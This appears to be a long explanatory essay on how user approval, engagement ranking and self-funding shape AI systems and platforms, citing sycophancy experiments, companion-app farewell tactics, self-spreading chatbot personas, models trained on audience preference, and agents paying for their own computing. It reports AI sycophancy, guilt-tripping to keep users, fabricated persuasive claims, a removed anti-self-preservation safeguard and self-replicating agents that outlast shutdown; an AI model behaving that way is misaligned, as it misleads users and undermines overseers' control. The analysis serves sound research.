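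The researchers chose posts on which Reddit had condemned the poster, so the human rate of agreement with the poster was necessarily zero. Any model that sometimes disagreed with Reddit for good reasons would have scored above zero. In a third test, the models endorsed 47 percent of statements about potentially harmful acts such as forging a signature, but that rate leaves out replies that took no explicit side. A typical model took a side on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the full set, which is still too many. The researchers found that models also endorsed more than humans under other ways of counting.

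Three experiments then measured how agreement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined that they were in one of four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. Reddit users had judged the person wrong in all four disputes. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

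The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeing adviser compared with the disagreeing one, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

| | Imagined dispute, reply in warm or neutral style | Imagined dispute, adviser labelled human or AI | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
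| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, the model's agreement made people about 25 percent more certain that they were right and 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise mend things. It also made them 13 percent more likely, by their own estimate, to use the model again. Participants trusted the model more when it agreed with them, and many called it "objective" or "fair". In letters to the other person in the dispute, half of the participants the model had agreed with apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

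If the likelihood of asking again and the willingness to repair the relationship are used as proxies for fitness and benefit, respectively, the covariance in the Price equation is negative for this pair of models. People would return more often to the adviser that left them less inclined to make peace. Some of the harm also falls on the person who is owed an apology, who didn't use the chatbot.

The experiments don't establish how large the harm is. They compare a model that always approves with one that always disapproves, but include no neutral model, so some of the difference could come from the disapproving model making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that participants often read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side of each.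 Some participants may have been right, in which case the disapproving model gave them bad advice. After a single conversation, participants reported what they intended to do, but nobody checked whether they later apologized or went back to the chatbot.

In the first experiment, the researchers wrote each reply in two styles, one warm and informal and the other machine-like. Approval affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but style made no significant difference to either. OpenAI could therefore, in principle, give GPT-4o's admirers the warmth they missed and still tell them when they are wrong. But people also gave better ratings to the adviser that approved, so a developer that follows ratings will tend to supply approval along with warmth.

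Telling users that advice comes from a machine doesn't seem to solve this. When the researchers labelled identical replies as human or AI, participants trusted the AI less and rated it lower, but its approval influenced them just as much.

### Loneliness and companion apps

Some people talked to GPT-4o every night, so a quarrel with a flatmate is a narrow test of it. In March 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a broader test, a four-week randomized trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation, then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialize less. But participants chose how much to use it, so the random assignment can't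 establish whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more.

Some companies make it harder for users to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. About four times in ten, the app answered the goodbye with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Users who felt manipulated were also more inclined to quit the app, so companies that use these tactics may lose customers in the long run.

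Users of these apps stayed longer without liking the reply that kept them there. Admirers of GPT-4o liked it, missed it and asked for it back, which is better evidence of benefit than a longer session.

There is a serious case that many of these users did benefit. They had used GPT-4o for months, so they had far more experience to judge it by than someone giving a single thumbs-up. After August 2025, they also chose it over GPT-5 while paying for a subscription that offered both. By the standard economists apply to repeat purchases, this is fairly strong evidence that they benefited. Some used the model for creative work, where a collaborator's enthusiasm can help even if it is undeserved. Others may have had nobody else to talk to. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reported experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, at least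 over periods of up to a week.

The model may have influenced how people judge it. Cheng's participants described a chatbot as objective even though it was following instructions to approve of them. Someone who has heard for six months that her ideas are brilliant is poorly placed to judge whether the conversations have been good for her, although she may well be right that they have.

GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 created a way to test whether the model had been good for its users, since everyone lost it in ChatGPT on the same day. Researchers could compare users' sleep, friendships and loneliness before and after that date with those of people who had already switched. They would have to wait some months before the second measurement, because early distress at losing GPT-4o would look much the same whether the model had been a comfort or a habit, just as smokers feel worse in the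 week after quitting.

### Personas that ask users to copy them

Users can spread a chatbot's characters as well as the model itself. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes characters that chatbots adopt in long conversations and that prompt users to create more of them. Lopez read hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and found a recurring pattern. From about April 2025, users announced that their ChatGPT had "awakened", gave it a name, and began posting long texts it had written about consciousness, recursion and spirals. They gradually stopped posting about their earlier interests.

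Some then posted what Lopez calls "seeds", short prompts that bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. Others saved "spores", longer files that describe one character so that a user can revive it in a new conversation or on another company's model. In a follow-up, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), Lopez estimates that about 30 percent of cases led to a project, such as spreading seeds, founding an online group or campaigning for AI rights. She traces the great majority of cases to GPT-4o. When she tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half worked.

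If the account is right, the seeds and spores meet Lewontin's three conditions: the texts vary, copies resemble their originals, and people repost some more than others. Users do the selecting when they decide what to paste, so a text's fitness depends on how well it persuades them to pass it on. This can happen without the text or the model wanting anything. A reader of Lopez's post compared the seeds to chain letters, which spread because they are short and contain an instruction to copy them. On this view, retiring a model removes one place where a character can appear, but the character's description survives in a file that another model can read.

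The evidence is very weak. One person, Lopez, searched for strange posts and found them, which is little evidence of how common they are. In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, she wrote that she had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. She had few full transcripts, so she often had to infer from style who had written a post and which model was involved. She had no comparison group, and nobody else classified the cases. Articles such as Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* add little independent support because they draw on her work.

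Her word "parasitic" also requires harm, and there is less evidence of harm than of the texts spreading. Lopez thinks most of these characters hurt their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but she also describes many cases as benign and says that outcomes ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. One reader called the claim that most are harmful "deeply unsupported". Another suggested that users who post on a chatbot's behalf may be misguided altruists who believe they are helping a being in distress. Lopez answered, correctly, that people's motives don't affect whether the relationship harms them, and said she hoped to do more proper research. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, notes that the talk of parasites has so far been mostly descriptive and asks what it would predict.

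Timing is her main evidence that GPT-4o was responsible. She blames the model's update of 27 March 2025 because the cases multiplied just afterwards, before the sycophantic release. OpenAI's rollback presumably restored that March version and so did nothing about these characters. She also reports that about half the accounts she followed had stopped posting such material since OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August. But subscribers soon got the model back, and many people drop an intense hobby within seven months. We can't tell how much the removal contributed without knowing how many would have stopped anyway.

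Lopez also cites a post about the August protest by an OpenAI employee known as "roon", who wrote that he had received many messages asking for GPT-4o's return and that GPT-4o had clearly written a lot of them. Most likely, people who already used the model for other writing also used it to write their complaints. Even so, GPT-4o was writing part of the evidence OpenAI would use to decide whether to keep it, and persuasive writing makes a small group of users sound more desperate than they are. By January 2026 OpenAI was relying on a count of how many subscribers selected a model, which is harder to inflate in this way.

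## Feeds and messages selected by audience response

ChatGPT users give an opinion deliberately when they press the thumbs-up button, but social media companies learn what people like mainly by recording what they click, answer and keep watching. Their software uses those records to choose what to show next. Developers can train language models in a similar way, by having an audience pick the message it prefers. Nobody has to open the app or believe the message, so both are fair tests of the premise that people choose what serves them.

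### How a feed ranks posts

An engagement-ranked feed starts with a pool of posts that a user might see. For each post, the software predicts how likely she is to do various things, such as like it, reply to it or linger on it. It multiplies each predicted chance by a weight that the company has set, adds up the results and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top:

**score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ**

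Here each p is a predicted chance and each w is its weight. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking used ten such predictions in April 2023, including the chances that a user would retweet a post, reply to it, watch its video or spend at least two minutes on it. TikTok reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

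An invented example shows how a post that people would rather not see can rank first. The last row is the average of users' answers when asked if they want more posts like this one, counting yes as 1, indifference as 0 and no as −1.

| | Weight | Angry political post | Friend's holiday post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 1 | 4% | 30% |
| Chance of a reply | 10 | 6% | 3% |
| Chance of lingering for two minutes | 5 | 20% | 8% |
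| Score | | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Want more like this? | | −0.3 | +0.5 |

The angry post wins because the formula counts furious replies the same as friendly ones, and time spent irritated the same as time spent enjoying a post. If the company could predict people's answers, it could add the last row to the formula. The friend's post would then win if the answers had a weight above 0.8. With a lower weight, the order would stay the same, but the company could still truthfully say that it takes users' wishes into account.

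Posts compete for places in the feed, and people who want an audience learn to write more of what ranks well. The AI systems that rank the posts also compete, because the company tries different versions on different users and keeps the one that performs best.

### The audit of Twitter

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown each user and hid them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed, which made up Twitter's alternative, chronological feed. Participants then went through all the posts in random order, rating the emotions in each post and their own reactions, and saying whether they wanted to see posts like it on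 Twitter.

Comparing the two feeds helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of users' own choices, because someone who follows angry people will see angry posts in either feed. The ranked feed was angrier than the chronological one by 0.47 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread between users on the chronological feed. It also contained more partisan posts and more hostility towards the other political side (both by 0.24). After reading it, users felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side.

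Users rated the posts chosen by Twitter's ranking slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the political posts it chose lower, by 0.18 standard deviations, and politics was also where the ranking made them angriest. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it, so the feed that held people longer was also the one they rated slightly better overall.

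This slightly favors the optimists, but it covers only readers' opinions of their own feeds, not the opinions of the people targeted by the hostility. The audit also doesn't show lasting harm. The researchers asked how people felt right after reading a post, and they cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps over a period of up to three months. However, neither study could compare the present with a world in which nobody had ever written posts to rank well. If years of ranking had already made people who post on Twitter angrier, the chronological feed would contain angrier posts too, and the audit would understate the effect.

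The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They judged every post, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-4 judging the posts' emotions and politics and got similar results, so the differences between the feeds don't seem to depend on how sensitive the participants were.

### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

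The audit compared two ways of ordering a platform's posts, while Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked whether users benefit from the platform at all. Economists usually infer benefit from use, and by that standard users must benefit, since social media had 5.24 billion active users in late 2025 and a typical user spent more than two hours a day on it. The researchers questioned that standard in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023.

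Students chose repeatedly between keeping an account and giving it up for four weeks in return for money. The researchers told them that their answers could determine a real offer, which gave them a reason to be honest. In one version of the choice, only the student would leave. In another, the researchers would also offer the other participants at her university money to leave. In the third, she decided whether all the participants, including herself, would leave. The table shows averages for current users, as summarized in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

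| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to give up the app by herself but would have paid $24 to get rid of it for the whole campus. Both answers make sense if being left out is unpleasant. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to her, using it along with everyone else is worth −$24, and leaving alone is worth $55 less, or −$79. She is right to stay on TikTok, but she would be better off if nobody on campus used it. Students who didn't use TikTok were already left out, and they would have paid $65 on average to have others leave, reasonably close to the $79 that the users' answers imply.

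People may therefore choose to use a platform that makes them worse off. A platform keeps a user as long as staying is better for her than leaving by herself, so its fitness depends on the $55, while whether it benefits her depends on the −$24. A company can raise the first figure by improving the product or by making life worse for people without it. In an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows text messages from other phones in green bubbles. The color may lead teenagers who dread the stigma to buy iPhones, although it doesn't improve the phone.

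The middle row of payments suggests that students would find it hard to quit by agreement. Even when others were going to be asked to leave, the average TikTok user wanted $39 to stay away, and about 70 percent of users wanted some payment. If a whole dormitory promised to quit, most residents would have a reason to break the promise. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

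The students who took part may not be typical. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users were willing to join a study that might require them to leave the platform, and many of those who refused said they didn't want to miss out. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. Valuations also varied widely. The median Instagram user valued the platform's existence at $10, so the negative average comes from a minority who disliked it strongly.

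The campus-wide departure never happened either. The researchers said they would carry it out if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but their recruiting company's panel included only about 7 percent of undergraduates at the colleges involved. They concede that their wording came close to deception. Participants in the Instagram study on average gave a mass departure about a 45 percent chance, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. That is reassuring, but people may still offer more money when they doubt they will have to pay it.

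The researchers also ran the experiment on navigation apps such as Google Maps, to test whether students simply disliked technology companies or enjoyed the thought of other people putting down their phones. Users highly valued the existence of these apps, and only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without them. Among TikTok and Instagram users who wished their platform didn't exist, the most common reason given for still using it was fear of missing out. The exact dollar amounts are doubtful, but the gap between the amounts for leaving alone and leaving together is too large for any of these problems to explain easily.

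### Language models trained to win an audience

Developers can train a language model on whatever an audience prefers, and the model can write new posts rather than only select existing ones, as a feed does. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models this way, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. (Moloch is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice what they value.) The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles.

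For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini played twenty people, each with a different life story, who commented on the messages and picked one. El and Zou trained the model on the messages that won. In a second version of the training, which usually worked better, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. After training, each model competed against its untrained version on material it hadn't seen, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content.

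The table gives the results of the second version. A win rate of 50 percent would mean that training made no difference.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
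| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, the model became more popular and less truthful, despite instructions to stick to the facts. Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the listing didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll in a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Training also made the campaign statements more populist. One statement described the candidate as a "defender of our Constitution" before training and as an opponent of the radical left's assault on it afterward.

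The percentages in the paper's abstract make the effects look larger than its table does. The abstract reports a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, which is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 test posts. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain with a 14 percent rise in deception, but the two figures come from different versions of the training, and the gain is in win rate, not goods sold.

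Lying doesn't seem to have caused most of the wins. Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 points, while its share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. The 0.3-point increase is also smaller than the differences between repeated checks of the untrained model, so it could be noise. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that success requires deception, but it does show that training on approval can let falsehoods accumulate when the audience doesn't penalize them.

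The result also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of life stories. The models again learned to win and became more populist and more likely to misrepresent products. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. A developer who tested a model with only one of these audiences could easily misjudge it.

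Real people might behave differently from either. El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's product descriptions. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), nearly matching the simulation. This is good evidence that the persuasive skill carries over to real people. It is weaker evidence about deception, because the participants bought nothing, so they never discovered that a case wasn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and can punish fabrication. A buyer who receives the wrong case can return it and leave a bad review. But a voter who believes a false campaign statement may never find out, and the whole electorate shares the harm from her mistake.

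OpenAI's checks rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through the company's fine-tuning service. The researchers found no similar restrictions on training for sales or social media engagement. These checks also can't stop anyone from training an open model like Qwen or Llama on their own computer, as El and Zou did.

### Switching, retention and asking people what they want

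Defenders of these markets can reply that people who dislike a service are free to leave it. Twitter users could turn the ranking off, so those who left it on may well have preferred it. Economists call this way of inferring benefit from choice "revealed preference". It works well for a navigation app, which most users would miss if it vanished. On social media, a person's choice to stay shows only that she gains from using the platform while her friends are on it. That gain can be large even if she would prefer that nobody used the platform.

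Switching has limited effects for the same reason. A user who turns off the ranking changes what she sees, but the people she follows still write for everyone else's ranked feeds. If she moves to a rival platform with a gentler feed, her friends don't move with her. Bursztyn and colleagues found negative valuations among students who used one platform and those who used several, so having an alternative didn't solve the problem.

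One argument that feeds will stay useful to people is that platforms want users to stay for years, and users who regret the time they spend eventually leave. Companies do test rankings for their effect on retention, the share of users who keep returning. On this reasoning, Milli and colleagues predicted that Twitter's ranking would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious. This was the only one of their five main predictions that failed. Readers did report more happiness, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, and anger rose most.

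Retention is still a better measure of usefulness than clicks, because a person who feels tricked by a headline may click once and not return. But people also stay because leaving would cut them off, and a retention figure doesn't distinguish them from people who stay because they like the service. The usual way of testing a new ranking adds to this problem, because the company gives the ranking to some users and compares them with the rest while the network around both groups stays much the same. The test can measure the individual's gain but will largely miss what happens to everyone, including non-users, when the whole platform changes.

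Companies could instead rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tested this by reordering the roughly twenty posts that each participant had judged, putting the ones they wanted most at the top. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It was also less hostile, but almost all of that reduction came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. People apparently want to read some divisive posts, so a feed ranked by what they say they want will still include them.

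The researchers reduced this problem by putting the less hostile post first when a user was equally keen on two. This cut hostile content without filling the feed with posts from the reader's own side. But it also introduced a value the user hadn't chosen, and somebody has to decide which values qualify. There were only about twenty posts to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so the experiment can't show how well the method would work on a whole platform. Platforms also have few such answers, since most people never fill in a survey or press "do not recommend". Predictions based on engagement cost almost nothing, which may explain why they remain the standard.

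### Lawsuits over addictive design

Users who can't correct a platform by leaving it may be able to do so in court. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a young woman known as Kaley by designing their services to be addictive. According to The News International's *‘Addictive by design’*, Kaley testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and became anxious and depressed at 10. Her lawyers argued that the companies designed features such as infinite scroll, which loads new posts endlessly, to keep people from stopping. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

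The companies dispute all this. Meta argued that teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on one app. Google told Android Authority for *Is the tide turning?* (2026) that YouTube is a "responsibly built streaming platform" and not a social media site. Meta's point has some force, because a jury's finding about one woman can't establish how Instagram affects the average teenager. But testimony at the trial suggested that Meta gave priority to young users because they were more likely to stay for years. A company that cares about long-term retention may therefore have more reason to recruit children.

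Kaley sued in 2023, after using these services for more than ten years, and her case took about three years to reach a verdict. A judge refused to overturn it in June 2026 (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed the following month (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial for undisclosed sums. By the time a court orders any change to a product in such a case, the company will probably have replaced its ranking software many times.

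A $6 million award won't change how either company designs its products, but hundreds of similar cases are pending in American courts. If 500 of them ended in the same award, the total would be $3 billion, enough to make a design that hooks children less profitable. The threat of such losses could influence companies well before any appeal is over. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for exposing minors to sexually explicit material and predators, which is more a failure to protect them than a problem with how content is ranked.

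Lawsuits are a poor remedy for the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe. Kaley could point to a diagnosis and a defendant, but a student who would pay $24 to be rid of TikTok on her campus has suffered a small loss, caused mostly by her classmates' legal decisions to use it. The researchers think their results particularly support rules against design features that heighten the fear of missing out. They also discuss taxes and broad restrictions on use.

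Australia has restricted children's use of social media, and Britain was piloting a ban for under-16s at the time of the Los Angeles verdict. A rule for a whole age group has an advantage over parents taking away one child's phone, because her friends lose access too and she has less to miss. It is uncertain whether children would welcome this, because Bursztyn and colleagues questioned only adults. If some children got around a ban, those who obeyed it would be off social media while their peers were still on it, which is the position that students paid most to avoid.

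## Agents that pay for their own computing

A court can order Meta to change Instagram because Meta decides what software Instagram runs. If an AI agent earned enough to rent its own servers, there might be no company with that control over it. People would still pay the agent, but that doesn't mean they would be choosing it. Someone who buys a $5 book from an agent probably hasn't considered whether the agent should exist next month, or how many copies of the agent there should be.

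*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At the first, a human sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by closing an account. At the second, the agent's expected income covers its model calls, software tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts, though the company hosting it can still switch it off. At the third, it starts copies of itself on other machines, so losing one machine doesn't end the lineage. At the fourth, it also revises its methods when websites change their rules, and could keep running after its creator lost interest or died. Qu and colleagues consider this a near-term possibility but concede there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions.

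### A rich bot and a program that stops at zero

Truth Terminal is probably the best-known AI system linked to a fortune. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist in Wellington, New Zealand, created the bot in 2024. It posts jokes and manifestos on social media, and Ayrey asks it what it wants and tries to carry out its wishes, according to *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025). The bot endorsed a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, whose market value then climbed to nearly $300 million. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* put the bot's holdings at more than $500,000.

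People also donated other tokens to the bot's wallets. Ayrey later sold most of one donation and kept over $7.4 million of it (Vasileva, *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*), partly as a possible way to cover operating expenses. In January 2025, Ayrey announced a foundation that can hire staff and buy computer chips for the bot (Pandey, 2025, *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto*). But other people decide how to spend the money, and the bot couldn't sign a transaction when Blockworks published *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*.

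Conway Research's Automaton, released in February 2026, is a free template for an agent that pays for computing from its own cryptocurrency wallet, without a trustee. Christopher (2026) explains in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that the program checks its balance at regular intervals, economizes when money runs low and stops when it reaches zero. Conway also rents servers and AI models to agents without requiring an account or an identity check. The project's founder announced that he had built the first AI to earn its existence and replicate without a human, but Christopher noted that nobody had yet verified whether the rental service worked at any meaningful scale.

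Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI. When an ordinary product gives bad results, someone who can change or cancel it finds out. The Automaton's feedback comes through its bank balance. Its designers intend it to survive only by honest work that people willingly pay for, but money it gets by cheating people raises the balance just as much.

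### Trials of AI shopkeepers and self-supporting agents

So far the agents' main problem has been making money. In April 2026 the start-up Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave Luna $100,000 and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. After about five months, just over $60,000 remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in around $20,000 and used about $20,000 worth of AI. The AI figure may be too low, because Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found that revenue lagged far behind the AI bill.

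The shop's loss is probably larger than the drop in its budget. If revenue went back into the budget, the shop spent roughly $60,000 in five months. Rent and AI alone come to about $57,500, which leaves almost nothing for stock and wages, so Andon Labs has presumably paid some bills separately. Revenue averaged about $130 a day. Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna also overpriced at least one book, listing a $25 history of the atomic bomb at $48.

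Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April and had less than $5,000 left of its initial $21,000. Much of that money went on setup, so the café's running costs may be more manageable.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an earlier, more successful trial, in which an agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices. In the first phase, Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss and, according to Anthropic, passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. With newer models, better tools and fixed procedures for checking prices, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But people still delivered the goods, stocked the fridge and rescued Claudius from bad deals, including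 an offer to hire a guard for less than the minimum wage.

Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to run a business the way a kind friend would. Luna was similarly lenient with its staff, giving no warnings for 27 late arrivals. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, is glad that it treats employees well, but told reporters that more ruthless models had made more profit in tests. If agents had to pay for their own computing, selection would therefore work against some of the gentleness that developers now train into them.

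Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *OpenLife*. They gave six agents $600 each and left them to find their own way of earning a living online. None earned enough to support itself before the money ran out, and from 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day to keep them running. One agent, sami, compiled its essays into a book, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a blog post apparently written by the same agent, gives different figures and mentions an earlier $50 job, but the income is trivial in both accounts.

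Masumori and colleagues attribute the agents' difficulties about equally to the agents themselves and to the internet. A language model that handles an assigned task well is much worse at finding tasks that would pay for its survival. Websites also demand phone numbers and proof that a visitor is human, and sami complained in a blog post about being banned from one writing platform and suspended from another. Those platforms exerted fairly effective selection pressure on agents.

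The researchers built their agents on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program whose default instructions tell agents not to pursue self-preservation, replication or power. They removed this safeguard, which took only an edit to a text file, and told the agents that they were artificial life. Spontaneous activity then rose steeply, though other changes may have contributed. The team monitored the agents, could stop any of them, and saw no attempts to escape or seize resources.

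### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists judge whether an outbreak will grow by its reproduction number, the average number of people that one infected person infects. A similar number applies to agents that spend their surplus on copies of themselves. Write L for an agent's expected lifetime in days before someone shuts it down, y for its daily income, c for its daily costs and k for the cost of setting up one copy. Then

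**R = L × (y − c) / k**

An agent leaves R copies on average, so the population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. In the invented example that follows, a copy costs $60.

| | Daily income | Daily costs | Lifetime | Lifetime surplus | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $12.00 | $9 | 30 days | $90 | 1.5 |
| Faster shutdown | $12.00 | $9 | 15 days | $45 | 0.75 |
| Income 10 percent lower | $10.80 | $9 | 30 days | $54 | 0.9 |
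| Faster shutdown, cheaper computing | $12.00 | $6 | 15 days | $90 | 1.5 |

Halving the agents' lifetime turns growth into decline. A 10 percent fall in income does the same, because the surplus is a small share of income and so shrinks by 40 percent. In the last row, a one-third fall in the cost of computing fully offsets the faster shutdown. Computing costs could easily fall that much within a year or two without anyone intending to help runaway agents.

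Qu and colleagues say a lineage persists only if its agents start new copies faster than others take old ones down. This condition is equivalent to the earlier one if agents spend all their surplus on copying. In the starting case, an agent can afford a copy every 20 days, so the lineage grows if its agents last longer than 20 days on average. The population doubles in about six weeks if the average lifetime is 30 days, and halves in the same time if it is 15 days.

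Growth on average doesn't guarantee survival. If copies and shutdowns happen at random at these rates, a lineage that starts with one agent and has an R of 1.5 still dies out two times in three, because the first agent is often shut down before it copies itself. With ten agents at the start, the chance that all their lineages die out is below 2 percent. A hobbyist who launches a dozen agents is therefore much more likely to start a lineage that survives than a single escaped agent is.

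The formula also counts fractions of copies. An agent shut down on day 30 has bought one copy and has $30 left. The formula counts that $30 as half a copy, which is right only if another agent inherits the money. This would happen in the lineages with a shared wallet that Qu and colleagues discuss, but the developer who set up the wallet could then stop new copies by emptying it. Income is also unlikely to stay constant. A thousand agents selling the same service compete for the same customers, so R falls towards 1 as the market fills.

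For Luna and the OpenLife agents, y − c has been negative, and no lifetime is long enough to make R positive. Most of them also relied on models run by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Such an agent can copy its instructions and memories to a new server, but the copy is useless if the developer refuses its requests. An agent can avoid this risk only by using a downloadable model, and it then has to pay for the hardware to run that model.

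### Who pays, and what they get for it

R depends on how much an agent earns, not on how it earns the money, so whether selection favours useful agents depends on where the money comes from.

Income from customers keeps an agent's fitness tied to its usefulness, within the limits that apply to any business. The OpenLife agents began by posting in bulk, but they got little response and one reader dismissed their work as "slop". They then shifted towards writing for a particular audience, which is the kind of market correction an optimist would predict. Less discerning customers put less pressure on agents to improve. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. Posts can earn that little each without being any good, provided enough people land on them.

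Speculators who bought GOAT presumably hoped to resell it at a profit, and the bot that made it famous did no work for them. Speculation can bring in far more money than honest work. At its $7.4 million valuation, Ayrey's holding in one token would cover OpenLife's allowance of $15 a day for about 1,350 years. An agent with that much money could run for a very long time without serving anyone, and could pay for more than 120,000 copies at $60 each.

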